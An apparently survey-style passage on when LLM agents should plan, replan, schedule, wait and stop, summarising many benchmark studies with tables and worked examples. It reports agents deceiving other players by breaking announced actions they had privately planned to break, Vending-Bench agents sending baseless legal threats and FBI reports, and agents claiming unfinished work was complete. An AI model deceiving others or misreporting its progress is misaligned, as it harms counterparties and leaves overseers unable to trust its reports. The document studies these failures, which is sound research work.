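Some departures from an announced plan are planned in advance. In *When Agents Lie*, models played repeated games in which they wrote a private plan, announced an action to the other players and then acted. When a model broke its announcement, it had usually written in its private plan that it would. Under the most deceptive conditions, this was true in more than 90% of cases. SPADE-Bench, a benchmark by Bu and colleagues (2026), scores agents' declared plans against the calls they execute under pressure.

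Whether a designer lets an agent adapt its plan or enforces the plan, the text of the plan does not show which steps ran. An agent that is free to adapt will skip some planned steps and take others that were not in the plan. An executor that enforces the plan can still run out of time or fail partway. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's plans for the subgoal executor averaged 13.7 subtasks, and the executor completed about two of them. Someone who read the plans as records would have credited the agent with an average of more than eleven subtasks per bug that it never finished. The executor still fixed 44.2% of the bugs, more than any other method tested with DeepSeek.

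## Experiments on when to plan and when to revise

Before each action, an agent must decide whether to keep its plan or write a new one. The old plan may be stale, meaning that its assumptions no longer match the environment, but a new plan takes time and money and may be worse. Kinny and Georgeff found that how often an agent should reconsider its plan depends on how fast the world changes. A language-model agent can also lose track of its task by replanning too often.

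### The benefit and cost of a new plan

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, express the choice as a comparison of benefit and cost. At step t, the agent has a context cₜ, which contains its latest observation and its history, and an existing plan pₜ₋₁. It either writes a new plan pₜ or keeps the old one. The benefit of writing one is the planning advantage:

A_plan = E[V(cₜ, pₜ) − V(cₜ, pₜ₋₁)].

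V is the future reward that the agent can expect if it continues with the given plan. E is the average over all the new plans that the model might write, including bad ones. The cost has three parts:

C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise.

The token cost rises with the length of the plan. The latency cost is the harm done by delay, which affects a robot but not an agent playing a game that waits for its move. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) warns that even an accurate planner can destabilise a robot if repeated calls to the planner become slow. The noise cost is the harm done by instability, as when an agent keeps changing direction. Paglieri and colleagues model it as k × f × (1 − Q), where f is how often the agent replans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k is a weight. The agent should write a new plan only when A_plan exceeds C_plan.

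In an example with invented numbers, an agent has copied 100 of the firm's 300 files when it notices that the storage is nearly full. On a scale where 100 points means certain success, the old plan is now worth 60. A new plan has an 80% chance of being good (worth 90) and a 20% chance of being poor (worth 40), so its average worth is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80. The planning advantage is therefore 20 points. Against this, the agent subtracts 2 points for tokens and 1 for delay. With k = 40, f = 0.25 and Q = 0.8, it also subtracts 40 × 0.25 × (1 − 0.8) = 2 for instability. The deductions total 5 points, which is less than the advantage of 20, so the agent should replan.

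If the storage had plenty of room, the old plan might be worth 79. The advantage of replanning would then be only 1 point, and the agent should keep copying. An agent that replanned at every step (f = 1) would lose 8 points to instability instead of 2, mostly when it had little to gain.

Agents do not do this arithmetic, and they can judge the old plan only from their context. If the context contains 100 false success messages, the old plan will look better than it is.

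The advantage of replanning usually grows as a plan ages, an effect Paglieri and colleagues call plan drift. Detailed plans go out of date sooner than general ones. In chess, for example, "control the centre" stays useful for longer than a list of moves. Plans also go out of date faster when the planner misunderstands the environment or the environment changes quickly.

### How often to plan

Paglieri and colleagues first tested fixed planning schedules. Llama-3.3-70B played Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and tries to survive. Some agents never planned, and others wrote a plan every k steps. Each schedule ran on 100 generated worlds.

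| When the agent planned | Share of maximum reward | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 34.3% | 560 |
| Every four steps | 37.9% | 11,511 |
| Every step | 34.9% | 38,836 |

Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps and did hardly better than never planning.

Results from a second task, finding a route through a network of points while seeing only nearby ones, suggest a reason. The researchers counted how often an agent returned to the point it had left two steps earlier. Agents that planned at every step did this most, though agents that never planned also did it often. Agents that planned at every step also reached the target less often than those that planned at moderate intervals. These results fit the idea that constant replanning makes an agent change course, but frequent plans also lengthen the context, which could hurt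 performance too.

Results for other models fit less well with the peak at intermediate planning frequencies that Paglieri and colleagues describe as a consistent trend. Llama-3.1-8B performed sharply worse the more it planned, both in Crafter and in a set of text adventures. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the route-finding task when it never planned or planned roughly once, at the start. In Crafter, planning at every step clearly worsened Gemini's performance, though this was partly because it confused the marker for a plan with the markers it had learned for its own reasoning.

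#### Teaching a model when to plan

When simply prompted with an instruction such as "plan only when necessary", models tended to plan either always or never.

The researchers therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B in two stages. In the first, it imitated 1,024 Crafter games played by the 70B model, which had planned every 2 to 12 steps. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded it for progress in the game. For comparison, they trained some copies on the same actions with the plans removed, and others with reinforcement learning alone.

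| Training | Agent that never plans | Agent that chooses when to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 27.4% | 21.0% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 29.8% | 38.7% |

Without examples to imitate, the model did worse when it could plan than when it couldn't. After both training stages, it slightly outscored the best 70B agent while writing 85% fewer tokens. That comparison favors the small model, because only it had trained on the game. The gap between 38.7% and 29.8% is better evidence that planning helps, since both of those agents went through the same two training stages.

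The study by Paglieri and colleagues is weaker evidence that choosing the right moment to plan helps, because they did not train an agent to plan on a fixed schedule for comparison. The gain may come from having plans at all. When they penalized agents for the tokens in their plans, the agents planned less often but scored about the same. The researchers suggest that a trained agent no longer needs to write down much of its planning.

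#### An experiment with the opposite result

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PilotRL*, found that an agent did best when it revised its plan at every step. Their model, also Llama-3.1-8B, wrote a numbered list of steps and rewrote the remaining ones after each action. They compared this with less frequent revision on BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows instructions and handles objects and doors.

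| Plan revised | Success score | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 68.2% | 15.8 |
| Every two steps | 62.6% | 18.2 |
| Every five steps | 53.3% | 24.5 |

Revising every five steps cost the agent 15 percentage points and made its routes more than half as long again.

Training may explain much of the conflict. Lu and colleagues had trained their model to revise at every step, so the slower schedules were unfamiliar to it. The Llama-3.3-70B agent had no training in planning on any schedule. The plans in *PilotRL* also listed specific actions, which go out of date quickly, while the Crafter prompt asked for a high-level plan. Each *PilotRL* revision left the earlier steps unchanged, which gave the agent fewer chances to change direction completely.

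Part of the 15-point drop may come from agents that reached their goal by a longer route. The 68.2% matches the model's score in the paper's main results, which combine task completion with route efficiency. DeepSeek-V3 simulated the environment and did the scoring. People who checked samples of its scores agreed with about 98% of them, but they did not check the simulation in the same way.

Results from other settings suggest that both findings can be right. *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026) tested a controller that pushes a block, using a learned model of how the block moves and no language model. It solved an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks when it replanned at every step and 12.9 when it replanned every six steps. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested agents on well-defined questions about data. Agents that planned the whole task and replanned only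 when needed were as accurate as agents with a shorter planning horizon and used fewer tokens. Small errors in predicting how a block slides soon add up, whereas a database usually stays the same while an agent queries it.

None of the language models in the two frequency experiments is strong by late-2026 standards. Gemini's results on the route-finding task are weak evidence that a stronger model needs fewer written plans on easy tasks, since they cover only one 2025 model and one task.

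### What should trigger a revision

A fixed schedule takes no account of what has happened. The alternative is to revise when there is a sign that the plan may be wrong. For the file-moving plan, the main triggers would work as follows:

| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A failed call | The copy command returns a "disk full" error | A command that reports success but does nothing |
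| An unmet precondition | A listing before the copy shows no destination folder | A condition that nobody thought to check |
| An unexpected result | After 50 copies, a listing shows one file | An error that does not appear in the listing |
| New information | A colleague says that 20 more files are coming | News that arrives during a long action |
| A timer | The agent reviews its plan after every 50 files | Damage done between reviews |

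#### Failed calls and unmet preconditions

Failed calls are the easiest trigger for plan revision to implement, because the harness already returns the error. But the harm may already have happened by the time a call fails. In *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026), the robot's software returns a short diagnosis of the failure, such as that a position is unreachable. The researchers warn that without a diagnosis, the language model may invent a plausible but wrong cause and revise its plan to fit it.

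Checking preconditions can catch a problem earlier. For example, an agent trained by Paglieri and colleagues made a sensible plan to craft an item but failed because it had not checked that a furnace was within reach.

*Towards Failure-Resilient Lifelong Learning Agents through Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning* (Yu, Chae and colleagues, 2026) compared checks at different times. Before each subtask, a simulated household robot turns its camera image into a scene graph, which lists the objects, their states and their arrangement. The robot compares this graph with graphs from earlier occasions when the scene was suitable for the same subtask. If none is similar enough, GPT-4o judges whether the robot can proceed. For example, if a cup is already in the coffee machine, GPT-4o explains the problem and the robot adds steps to remove the cup before it inserts the mug.

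The researchers' own test set contains 150 cases in which the original plan fails:

| When the robot checks | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 109 s |
| After the whole task | 58.7% | 195 s |
| After each subtask | 66.7% | 169 s |
| Before each subtask, with scene graphs | 78.7% | 143 s |
| Before each subtask, GPT-4o with images only | 50.0% | 210 s |

Checking before each subtask was more successful and faster than checking afterwards, but only with a good check. Checking beforehand by having GPT-4o judge the camera images directly did worse than checking afterwards with the better method. The advantage of checking beforehand was also smaller on a set of 100 failures from earlier research, at 72.0% against 67.8%. Every case in these sets contains a failure, so the results are little help in estimating how much time the checks would waste on ordinary tasks.

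After noticing a problem, an agent also needs to work out what is wrong. When Yu and colleagues removed the step in which the language model does this, the success rate fell from 75.7% to 37.7%.

#### Unexpected results

An agent can also predict the result of each action and revise when the observation differs. Zhu and colleagues used this signal to stop a batch of actions early. Jeong, Kim and Lee (2026), in *TAPE*, use it to trigger a new plan. Their system works in four stages:

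1. The language model writes several plans, each with the state it expects after every action. The system merges matching states, so that the plans form one graph.
2. A conventional solver picks the best path through the graph that stays within the budget.
3. The system restricts the model's output so that it can produce only the next action on that path.
4. After each action, the system compares the actual state with the predicted one. If they differ, it returns to the first stage.

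Jeong and colleagues tested *TAPE* on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed against a wall may be stuck there for good. The agent also had to finish within two moves of the shortest solution. With GPT-4.1 mini, ReAct succeeded in 5% of runs, a plan written in advance in 17% and *TAPE* in 46%. Removing parts of the system gave these results:

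| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Solver, restricted output and replanning | 46% |
| Solver and restricted output, no replanning | 38% |
| Replanning only | 37% |
| None of the three | 11% |

The standard errors are 3 to 5 points, so the drop from 46% to 38% could be chance. The rise from 11% to 37% is far too large to be chance, so replanning helped most when the agent had no other protection. Because nothing in Sokoban moves by itself, a mismatch means the model either predicted wrongly or made a different move from the one it planned.

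The solver helped less than the theory behind it might suggest. If each proposed action is bad with probability ε, independently of the others, then all d proposals for a step are bad with probability ε^d. The agent with a single plan proposed a bad move in 47.7% of states. Two independent proposals per state would cut this to about 23%, but *TAPE* reduced it only to 36.7%. Plans from the same model probably share many mistakes, and in some states they may all contain the same move.

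Stronger models still benefited from the full system. GPT-5 nano, a small reasoning model, scored 66% with ReAct and 98% with the full system. Jeong and colleagues did not report how much of that gain came from replanning.

#### New information and timers

Agents sometimes revise a plan for reasons that come from outside it. Lima and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to control a robot arm on wheels and a simulated farm robot. When the farm robot's battery ran low, the agent interrupted its round, drove back to charge and resumed where it had stopped. In another test, the agent changed its plan after a user said they preferred the power drill to the screwdriver.

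The agent learned of events such as a low battery only by checking for them between actions, so on a long drive the robot could keep moving away from its charger after its battery ran low. The agent also checked irregularly, sometimes several times in a row, despite repeated changes to its instructions. Lima and colleagues describe seven experiments but give no success rates, so their work shows which problems occur but not how often.

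Replanning on a specific trigger usually takes far fewer revisions than replanning on a timer. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent that replanned when its partner's behaviour contradicted its expectations did so fewer than ten times per episode in most cases. Agents that replanned every ten steps, after set events or on the advice of another language model typically did so tens of times or more, and earned a similar reward. *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared a trigger based on a robot's progress with a check by a vision model every five steps. The trigger reduced model calls from 57–110 per episode to 0.2–2. Of the episodes with a revision, 34% to 61% succeeded.

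A timer still has the advantage of not depending on any sign of a problem. An agent that lists the new folder after every 50 copies will notice if the folder is missing, even if every command reported success.

### Repairing a plan or starting again

An agent that decides to revise its plan can repair it or write a new one. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) describes repair as changing the affected steps and continuing with the task. A new plan replaces all the remaining steps.

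Repair suits a local fault with a known cause. A robot can't take milk from a closed fridge, for example, so the plan only needs an extra step to open the door. *GAVEL* (2026) tested a system that makes such repairs automatically, using a graph model of the world, and asks the language model to replan only for problems that the graph can't settle. The models were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B:

| Method | Success, 4B | Success, 8B | Model calls per task, 4B and 8B |
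|---|---|---|---|
| One plan, no correction | 21.8% | 41.2% | not given |
| Model replans after each reported error | 55.4% | 76.4% | 3.4 and 2.7 |
| Automatic repair, then limited replanning | 88.8% | 91.8% | 1.7 and 1.5 |

The small models often failed to fix an error even when the system reported it. Stronger models would probably need less help. The graph also supplied accurate rules about the actions, so the comparison does not prove that repair is better in general.

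A new plan makes more sense when the agent has learned that its original understanding was wrong. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) let agents explore a website and then replan once. The new plans matched human-written plans less closely, with perfect matches falling from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary language. But the agents completed substantially more of their subgoals, because the new plans fitted what they had found on the site.

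A repaired plan can keep a false assumption from the old plan, while a fresh plan can lose a safeguard the old one had. For example, a new plan for moving files, written in a hurry, may leave out the step of comparing the files before deletion.

### Revising from the observed state

When an agent revises its plan, the original start state is out of date, so the agent needs to know the current state. Researchers often have to state this explicitly. The replanning prompts in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) instruct the model to continue from the failed step, not from the initial state. Zhu and colleagues tell the model in one prompt that the environment "has NOT been reset", and include the agent's current state and the actions and observations so far.

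In a separate prompt, Zhu and colleagues ask the model for a safe step to resume from and tell it to answer 1 if it is unsure. As with any retry, restarting from step 1 is safe only if repeating the earlier actions does no harm.

Continuing from the failed step also has a weakness, because it assumes that the earlier steps worked. The update rule in *PilotRL* leaves every step up to the current step number unchanged, but that number only counts the actions the agent has taken, whether or not they had their intended effects. *PIVOT* (2026) instead searches the record of executed actions for the point where the plan stopped meeting the user's requirements, and rewrites the remaining steps. How well this works depends on how accurately the record reflects the environment.

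In the file-moving example, the agent has ticked the first two steps, although the new folder does not exist and the 300 copies have left a single file. Suppose that it now tries to compare the counts, but the comparison program crashes. This failed call is a good reason to revise the plan, and the outcome depends on the state from which the agent revises:

| | Revising from the ticked list | Revising from a fresh listing |
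|---|---|---|
| Assumed state | The new folder holds 300 copies | There is no new folder, only one file with its name; the old folder holds 300 originals |
| Diagnosis | The comparison program is broken | The copying failed |
| Revised plan | Skip the comparison, delete the originals, report back | Rename the stray file, create the folder and confirm that it exists, copy, compare, delete, report back |
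| Result | 299 files are lost | The originals stay in place until the copies exist |

The stray file contains the last client file the agent copied. The old folder holds the only copies of the other 299, and the first revised plan would delete them. That plan looks reasonable to anyone who reads only the task list.

Revising the plan more often would not have saved the files, because an agent that rewrote its plan from the ticked list after each of the 300 commands would have started from the same false assumption every time.

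Observations also go out of date. While collecting objects onto one table, Lima and colleagues' robot put down a box without looking at the table again, and the placement succeeded only because there was still plenty of room. Later in the same run, the robot treated its information about another table as out of date and went back to look. An agent deleting the firm's files needs a listing taken immediately beforehand.

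## Experiments on scheduling, waiting and stopping

An agent with a sound plan still has to decide when to start each step and when to stop. It can waste time by running independent steps one after another, act as if a delivery has arrived when it has not, or stop before the goal is met.

### Steps that can run at the same time

A numbered list puts all the steps in order, although many don't need the ones listed before them. A dependency graph shows only the order that the task requires. An arrow connects one step to another if the second needs the first one's result. A scheduler can then start every step whose prerequisites have finished, even while other steps are running.

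Suppose that the agent prepares a report before it moves the firm's 300 client files:

| Step | Takes | Needs | Starts at minute | Finishes at minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Scan the files for viruses | 10 min | nothing | 0 | 10 |
| B. Export the client register | 4 min | nothing | 0 | 4 |
| C. Match the register to the file names | 6 min | B | 4 | 10 |
| D. Write the report | 3 min | A and C | 10 | 13 |

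One at a time, the steps take 10 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 23 minutes. With parallel dispatch they take 13. Each step finishes at

finish(i) = duration(i) + the latest finish among the steps that i needs.

The longest chain of dependent steps sets the minimum time. Here the chain of A and D and the chain of B, C and D tie for longest at 13 minutes, so a faster virus scan would save no time unless B or C also became faster.

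Running steps in parallel requires a more accurate plan than running them in listed order. In the file-moving plan, deleting the originals depends on comparing the counts. If the planner omits that dependency, an executor that follows the list still compares before it deletes, because the comparison is listed first. A parallel executor could start deleting the originals while files are still being copied.

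LLMCompiler brought parallel tool calling to language-model agents in 2023. Its planner writes the tool calls and their dependencies, and a separate component starts each call once its inputs are available. AsyncHow, a 2024 test, measures how well models can work out the shortest time needed to finish an everyday plan with overlapping steps. GPT-4 did poorly without worked examples, and prompting models to treat the plan as a graph improved the results.

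Robotouille, a simulated kitchen from 2025, tested whether agents could schedule work around delays. For example, a cook can chop vegetables while water boils, but has to remember to come back to the pot. A ReAct agent using GPT-4o, now an old model, completed 47% of the tasks without such delays and 11% of those with them.

Long lists cause a different scheduling problem. Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues (2026) observed in *RunAgent* that a model told to do something for every item in a list usually does it for only some of them, though they give no figures. Their system's FORALL keyword turns such a step into one sub-step per item and collects the results at the end. With 300 files, the harness would have 300 sub-steps to track. The sub-steps don't depend on one another, so a scheduler could run many at once, although RunAgent itself runs steps in sequence.

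### Treating an expected arrival as an arrival

The 13-minute schedule assumes that the virus scan takes exactly ten minutes. If it takes 15, the agent can't start the report until minute 15. A scheduler that starts step D at minute 10 because the scan was due to finish then will produce a report without the scan's result.

Agents made this mistake repeatedly when they had to wait for deliveries. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day and could use up to 2,000 messages. It ordered stock from suppliers by email and sent a second agent to fill the machine. Each tool call advanced the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours, and the agent could also skip to the next morning.

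After placing an order, the agent received a confirmation with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it often assumed the goods had arrived and told the second agent to restock the machine. But the goods could arrive later in the day, and the second agent would then report that they were not in the inventory. The simplest response was to wait for the email announcing the delivery, or to check the inventory again later.

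Instead, many agents looked for a different explanation. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed and announced its closure. The agent could not end the simulation, so its announcement changed nothing in the environment. When the $2 fee continued, it reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent also mistook goods in transit for delivered goods. It later wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, which the harness could not execute, for about 1,300 messages.

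Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the inventory once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It then emailed the supplier every day with legal threats, shortening its deadlines from 30 days to one second, though the goods had arrived in the meantime. An agent using Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from a similar breakdown after it noticed that the delivery email was dated later than its failed attempt to restock.

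These models are all old, and each had only five runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. A full context window does not seem to explain the failures. The correlation between the day an agent's context window filled up and the day its sales stopped was only 0.167, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context window was full.

The four grades of effect that Xu and colleagues distinguish, from attempted to verified, also apply to an order:

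| What the agent has | Grade of the delivery | What the agent can reasonably do |
|---|---|---|
| A sent order | attempted | wait for a confirmation |
| A confirmation with an expected date | accepted | plan a check for that date |
| The expected date has come | still accepted | check the inventory |
| An email announcing the delivery | committed, according to the email | check the inventory, then restock |
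| A listing that shows the right goods | verified | restock |

The date alone never raises the grade. Restocking requires the goods to be in the inventory, and a date in a confirmation only makes this likely.

A waiting agent can sleep until the harness reports an event, such as a new email, or it can check the inventory on a timer. Waking on an event avoids useless checks but fails if the message never comes. A timer doesn't depend on a message but adds some delay. If the agent checks every four hours and the goods are equally likely to arrive at any time, it will find them two hours late on average. Using both covers a lost message with little extra work. The agent also needs a deadline, such as three days after the expected date, after which it asks the supplier what has happened.

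### Later vending experiments

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a harder version of Vending-Bench that lasts a simulated year and adds adversarial suppliers and delays. Recent models can keep a business running for that long. In a version where agents compete, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). We can't tell from a final balance whether an agent misread delivery dates.

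*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined individual decisions as well as final results. Its agents ran 20 vending machines for 180 days with 40,000 yuan, one shared warehouse and a catalogue of 1,372 products. The instructions warned that suppliers promised delivery in three days but might deliver early or late, and a daily report listed arrivals and delayed orders. For comparison, a conventional program followed fixed rules, including one that accounted for orders in transit before buying more stock.

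All 15 agent runs made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program. It ended with an average of 309,000 yuan, compared with 211,000 for the program and 92,000 to 148,000 for the other four models. Waiting was only one difficulty, since the agents also had to choose products, set prices and decide which machines to visit.

In one run, Kimi K3 tried to restock seven sites while an order was still in transit. The simulator rejected all 49 requests because the warehouse did not have enough of the requested products. The agent had seen that the warehouse held 4,701 units in total, but not whether those included the products it needed. After the rejections, it ended the day and waited for the delivery, which was a much better response than the breakdowns of 2025.

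Other agents corrected a mistake and then repeated it. GLM-5.3-Flash requested four units of a product for each of four sites when the warehouse had only three units. After the simulator rejected the requests, the agent sent the three units to one site. Five days later, it made the same four impossible requests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash returned to one machine after a day to add four items. The visit cost 35 yuan, but the machine had earned 5.14 yuan in gross profit since the previous visit. Shi and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how common such mistakes are.

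### Reasons for stopping

An agent may stop for six different reasons, and only the first of them means that it has succeeded:

| Reason | What it establishes | In the file-moving example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal verified | A check found every part of the goal to be true | A fresh listing shows 300 files in the new folder and none in the old one, and the firm has its report |
| Plan exhausted | No planned steps remain | All five items have ticks |
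| No progress | Recent actions have not improved the result | Three listings in a row show the same 120 copies |
| Budget spent | The agent has used up its time, money or calls | The agent reaches its limit of 500 calls |
| Goal unreachable | No available action can achieve the goal | The agent can't get permission to write to the new storage |
| Handover to a person | Someone else has to decide | Two clients have files with the same name |

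Reaching the end of a plan is weak evidence of success, though agents and users often treat it as proof. It shows only that the agent has gone through its own list. The list may have left out a necessary step, and the agent may have ticked off a step without completing it.

Some systems are designed to finish a plan even when steps fail. In RunAgent, each step's output has to pass several checks. If a step fails too many times, the system accepts an ordinary answer from the language model instead, so that the rest of the plan can run. The system logs the errors, but a user who sees only that the plan has finished can't tell which steps passed.

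A plan can also fail when every step works. *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that make valid searches and get valid responses, with no errors in the log, but never find the evidence they need because their plan could not produce it.

A run that stops for any of the other reasons may still have partly succeeded, so the harness should record the reason. A run that ran out of budget may only need more time, while one that lacked permission needs a person. The tests with unsolvable tasks showed that agents are poor at recognising when a goal is unreachable.

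### Requiring evidence before an agent stops

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tested a harness that checks an agent's evidence before letting it finish. Before the run, someone lists the answers the task requires and what would count as evidence for each. To finish, the agent has to link every answer to specific tool results in the log. A conventional program then checks that those results exist, came from successful calls and concern the right subject and dates. It also repeats any calculation, so for a question about total sales in March, it would add up the March figures again. If any check fails, the run continues.

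Liu compared this program with three other ways of deciding whether a run could end. The agent had to answer questions about generated data, for example by finding a total or comparing two periods. It started half of the runs with everything it needed and the other half with something missing or wrong.

| What decided whether to stop | Unsupported stops, of 66 incomplete runs | Refusals to stop, of 66 complete runs | Supported answers, of all 132 runs |
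|---|---|---|---|
| Critic from existing agent software | 47 | 0 | 84 |
| The same critic within its full controller | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Language model that read the whole log | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| Program that checked the evidence | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The language model that read the log prevented many unsupported stops, but it also kept about a third of the complete runs from ending. The program prevented every unsupported stop and let every complete run end. It used an average of 0.9 more decisions and about 4,650 more tokens per run than the controller.

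Liu treats "continue" and "stuck" as separate results when an agent fails the program's checks, because the agent may still have a way to get a missing answer. In an earlier test on fixed snapshots, the critic declared the agent stuck in all 36 cases where the agent was repeating a call but could still have recovered.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. Liu built the incomplete cases by introducing known faults, most of which the program was designed to detect, and real tasks rarely come with a complete list of required answers. The program also checks the log, not the environment, so the disastrous file move would pass if the requirement were 300 successful copy commands.

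### How often agents stop too early or too late

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven multi-agent systems and sorted their failures into a taxonomy called MAST. In 12.4% of the failures, the agents did not recognise the conditions for stopping, which can lead them to continue needlessly. In another 6.2% they stopped too early, and in 15.7% they needlessly repeated steps they had already finished. These percentages are shares of all recorded failures, not of runs, so they don't show how likely a run is to end at the wrong time.

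Later taxonomies divide the same problem differently. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) uses "termination miss" to mean that an agent keeps acting after it has given its final answer. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that work for different people. It includes the case of an agent that files its result while a request to another agent is outstanding, which is a mistake about both waiting and stopping.

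#### Work after the problem is solved

Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, measured how long programming agents keep working after they have fixed a bug. They saved the state of the code after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. In successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, the medians were:

| Model | Steps after the first correct version | Share of the run |
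|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 16 | 35% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 57 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6 | 36% |

Agents spent about half to two thirds of these extra steps on checks, such as running tests, and most of the rest on reading code. The extra work left a broken final version in 1% to 8% of the runs that had reached a correct one, depending on the model and benchmark.

Not all of this work should be counted as wasted, because the agents could not see the hidden tests and so did not know when a change was correct. If Qwen3-Coder had always stopped after its first change to the code, its success rate would have fallen from 43.8% to about 36%. That first change was correct in 82% of the runs that ever reached a correct version, but fewer than half of all runs reached one. For Laguna-XS.2 on a benchmark with nine programming languages, the same policy would have cut success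 from 48% to about 25%.

Some of the extra steps are therefore needed to find out whether the work is finished. Cim and colleagues' figures show how much a perfect stopping rule could save, and any real rule would save less.

#### Stopping with time to spare

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, found that agents often stop early in tasks where they can keep improving their score. They analysed 665 runs on AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of the runs, the agent ended the work itself, at a median of 32% of the time allowed. On FrontierSWE, a set of software tasks with a 20-hour limit, 77% of 1,517 runs ended early.

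Stopping early is a mistake only if the agent could still improve its score. To test this, Zheng and colleagues compared each run that stopped with other runs by the same model on the same task that had similar scores at that moment but kept going. By the deadline, the runs that kept going had gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. Many agents had therefore stopped when further work would probably have raised their scores.

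The agents tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not it had improved their score. On AutoLab, only 26% of the last submissions before a stop were new best results, compared with 47% of the other submissions in the same runs. In 87% of the runs they ended, the agents claimed in their final message that the work was complete. They checked the time in only 10% of all runs.

Zheng and colleagues then used the recorded runs to estimate what would happen if the harness started a fresh run whenever an agent quit, and kept the best result. Estimated scores rose by 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE within the same time limits. The extra attempts used about another quarter of the time limit on AutoLab and another fifth on FrontierSWE. Returning the last attempt instead of the best one lowered scores by about 8 points.

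Whether these agents stopped too early also depends on the cost of their time. GPT-5.5 typically used 21% of the time allowed on AutoLab and gained the least of the seven models, but it gained more per hour of work than any model except Gemini 3.1 Pro. That may suit a user who pays by the hour, but it will not suit one who wants the best result by the deadline.

The two studies differ mainly in their tasks. A bug fix either passes the hidden tests or doesn't, so nothing the agent does after a correct fix can raise its score. A slow program, however, can nearly always be made a little faster. An agent that tends to stop after one round of work and checking could therefore keep working after it has fixed the bug, but stop optimizing the program while useful improvements remain.

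### When another attempt is worthwhile

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, success is worth V and each attempt costs c, the agent should try again when

pV > c.

Suppose success earns an agent 10 points and every attempt uses 1.5 points. With a 20% chance of success, an attempt earns 0.2 × 10 = 2 points on average, which is more than it uses, so the agent should go ahead. With a 10% chance, it earns only 1 point on average, so the agent should stop. The break-even point is a 1.5/10, or 15%, chance of success.

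A small error in the estimate can therefore reverse the decision, and the losses grow if the agent repeats the mistake. Suppose the agent estimates the chance of success at 20% per attempt when it is really 10%, and keeps trying until it succeeds. It will need ten attempts on average, which cost 15 and earn 10. If the chance is really 20%, it will need five attempts on average, which cost 7.5 and also earn 10. An agent that wrongly estimated this chance at 10% would stop at once and give up an average profit of 2.5. If the task is impossible, an agent that sticks to its estimate of 20% will never stop.

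Failed attempts should change the estimate. Say that the agent thinks there is an even chance that the task is possible at all and that, if it is, each attempt has a 40% chance of working. The first attempt then has a 20% chance of success. Each failure makes it more likely that the task is impossible:

| Failures so far | Chance that the task is possible | Chance that the next attempt works | Decision |
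|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | try |
| 1 | 37.5% | 15% | break-even |
| 2 | 26.5% | 10.6% | stop |

The agent should make one or two attempts and then stop or try something different. A fixed limit on attempts caps the loss if the agent fails to adjust its estimate. With a limit of five, it can lose at most 7.5, however wrong the estimate is. The calculation also assumes that a failed attempt does no damage and that the agent can recognise success. If it mistakes a failure for a success, it will stop too early whatever its estimate of p.

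#### Better judgements of whether a plan can work

Wang and colleagues found that agents' estimates of whether a plan could work were overconfident, and tried to improve them. In their system, a planner proposes nine possible next steps. Three agents with different information score each step and predict how the others would score it. The system favours steps whose scores remain high across the three agents. When its choice differs from the planner's favourite, it writes a warning that the planner sees in later rounds. The run ends when one of the agents judges that there is enough evidence to answer the question, or after ten rounds.

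Average accuracy on six sets of questions rose from 36.5% to 46.3%. Choosing steps in this way did not help on its own. Without the warnings, accuracy on one set that relies heavily on searching was 36.8%, compared with 40.0% with neither method. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often runs ended too early or too late, so the improvement may have come entirely from better searches. A language model still decides when the evidence is sufficient, and it can be overconfident about that too.

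#### Why "no progress" can mislead

For work that improves by degrees, an agent has to consider the size of the next improvement as well as its chance. Zheng and colleagues write the expected gain from one more step as

D = π(x) μ(g) − c.

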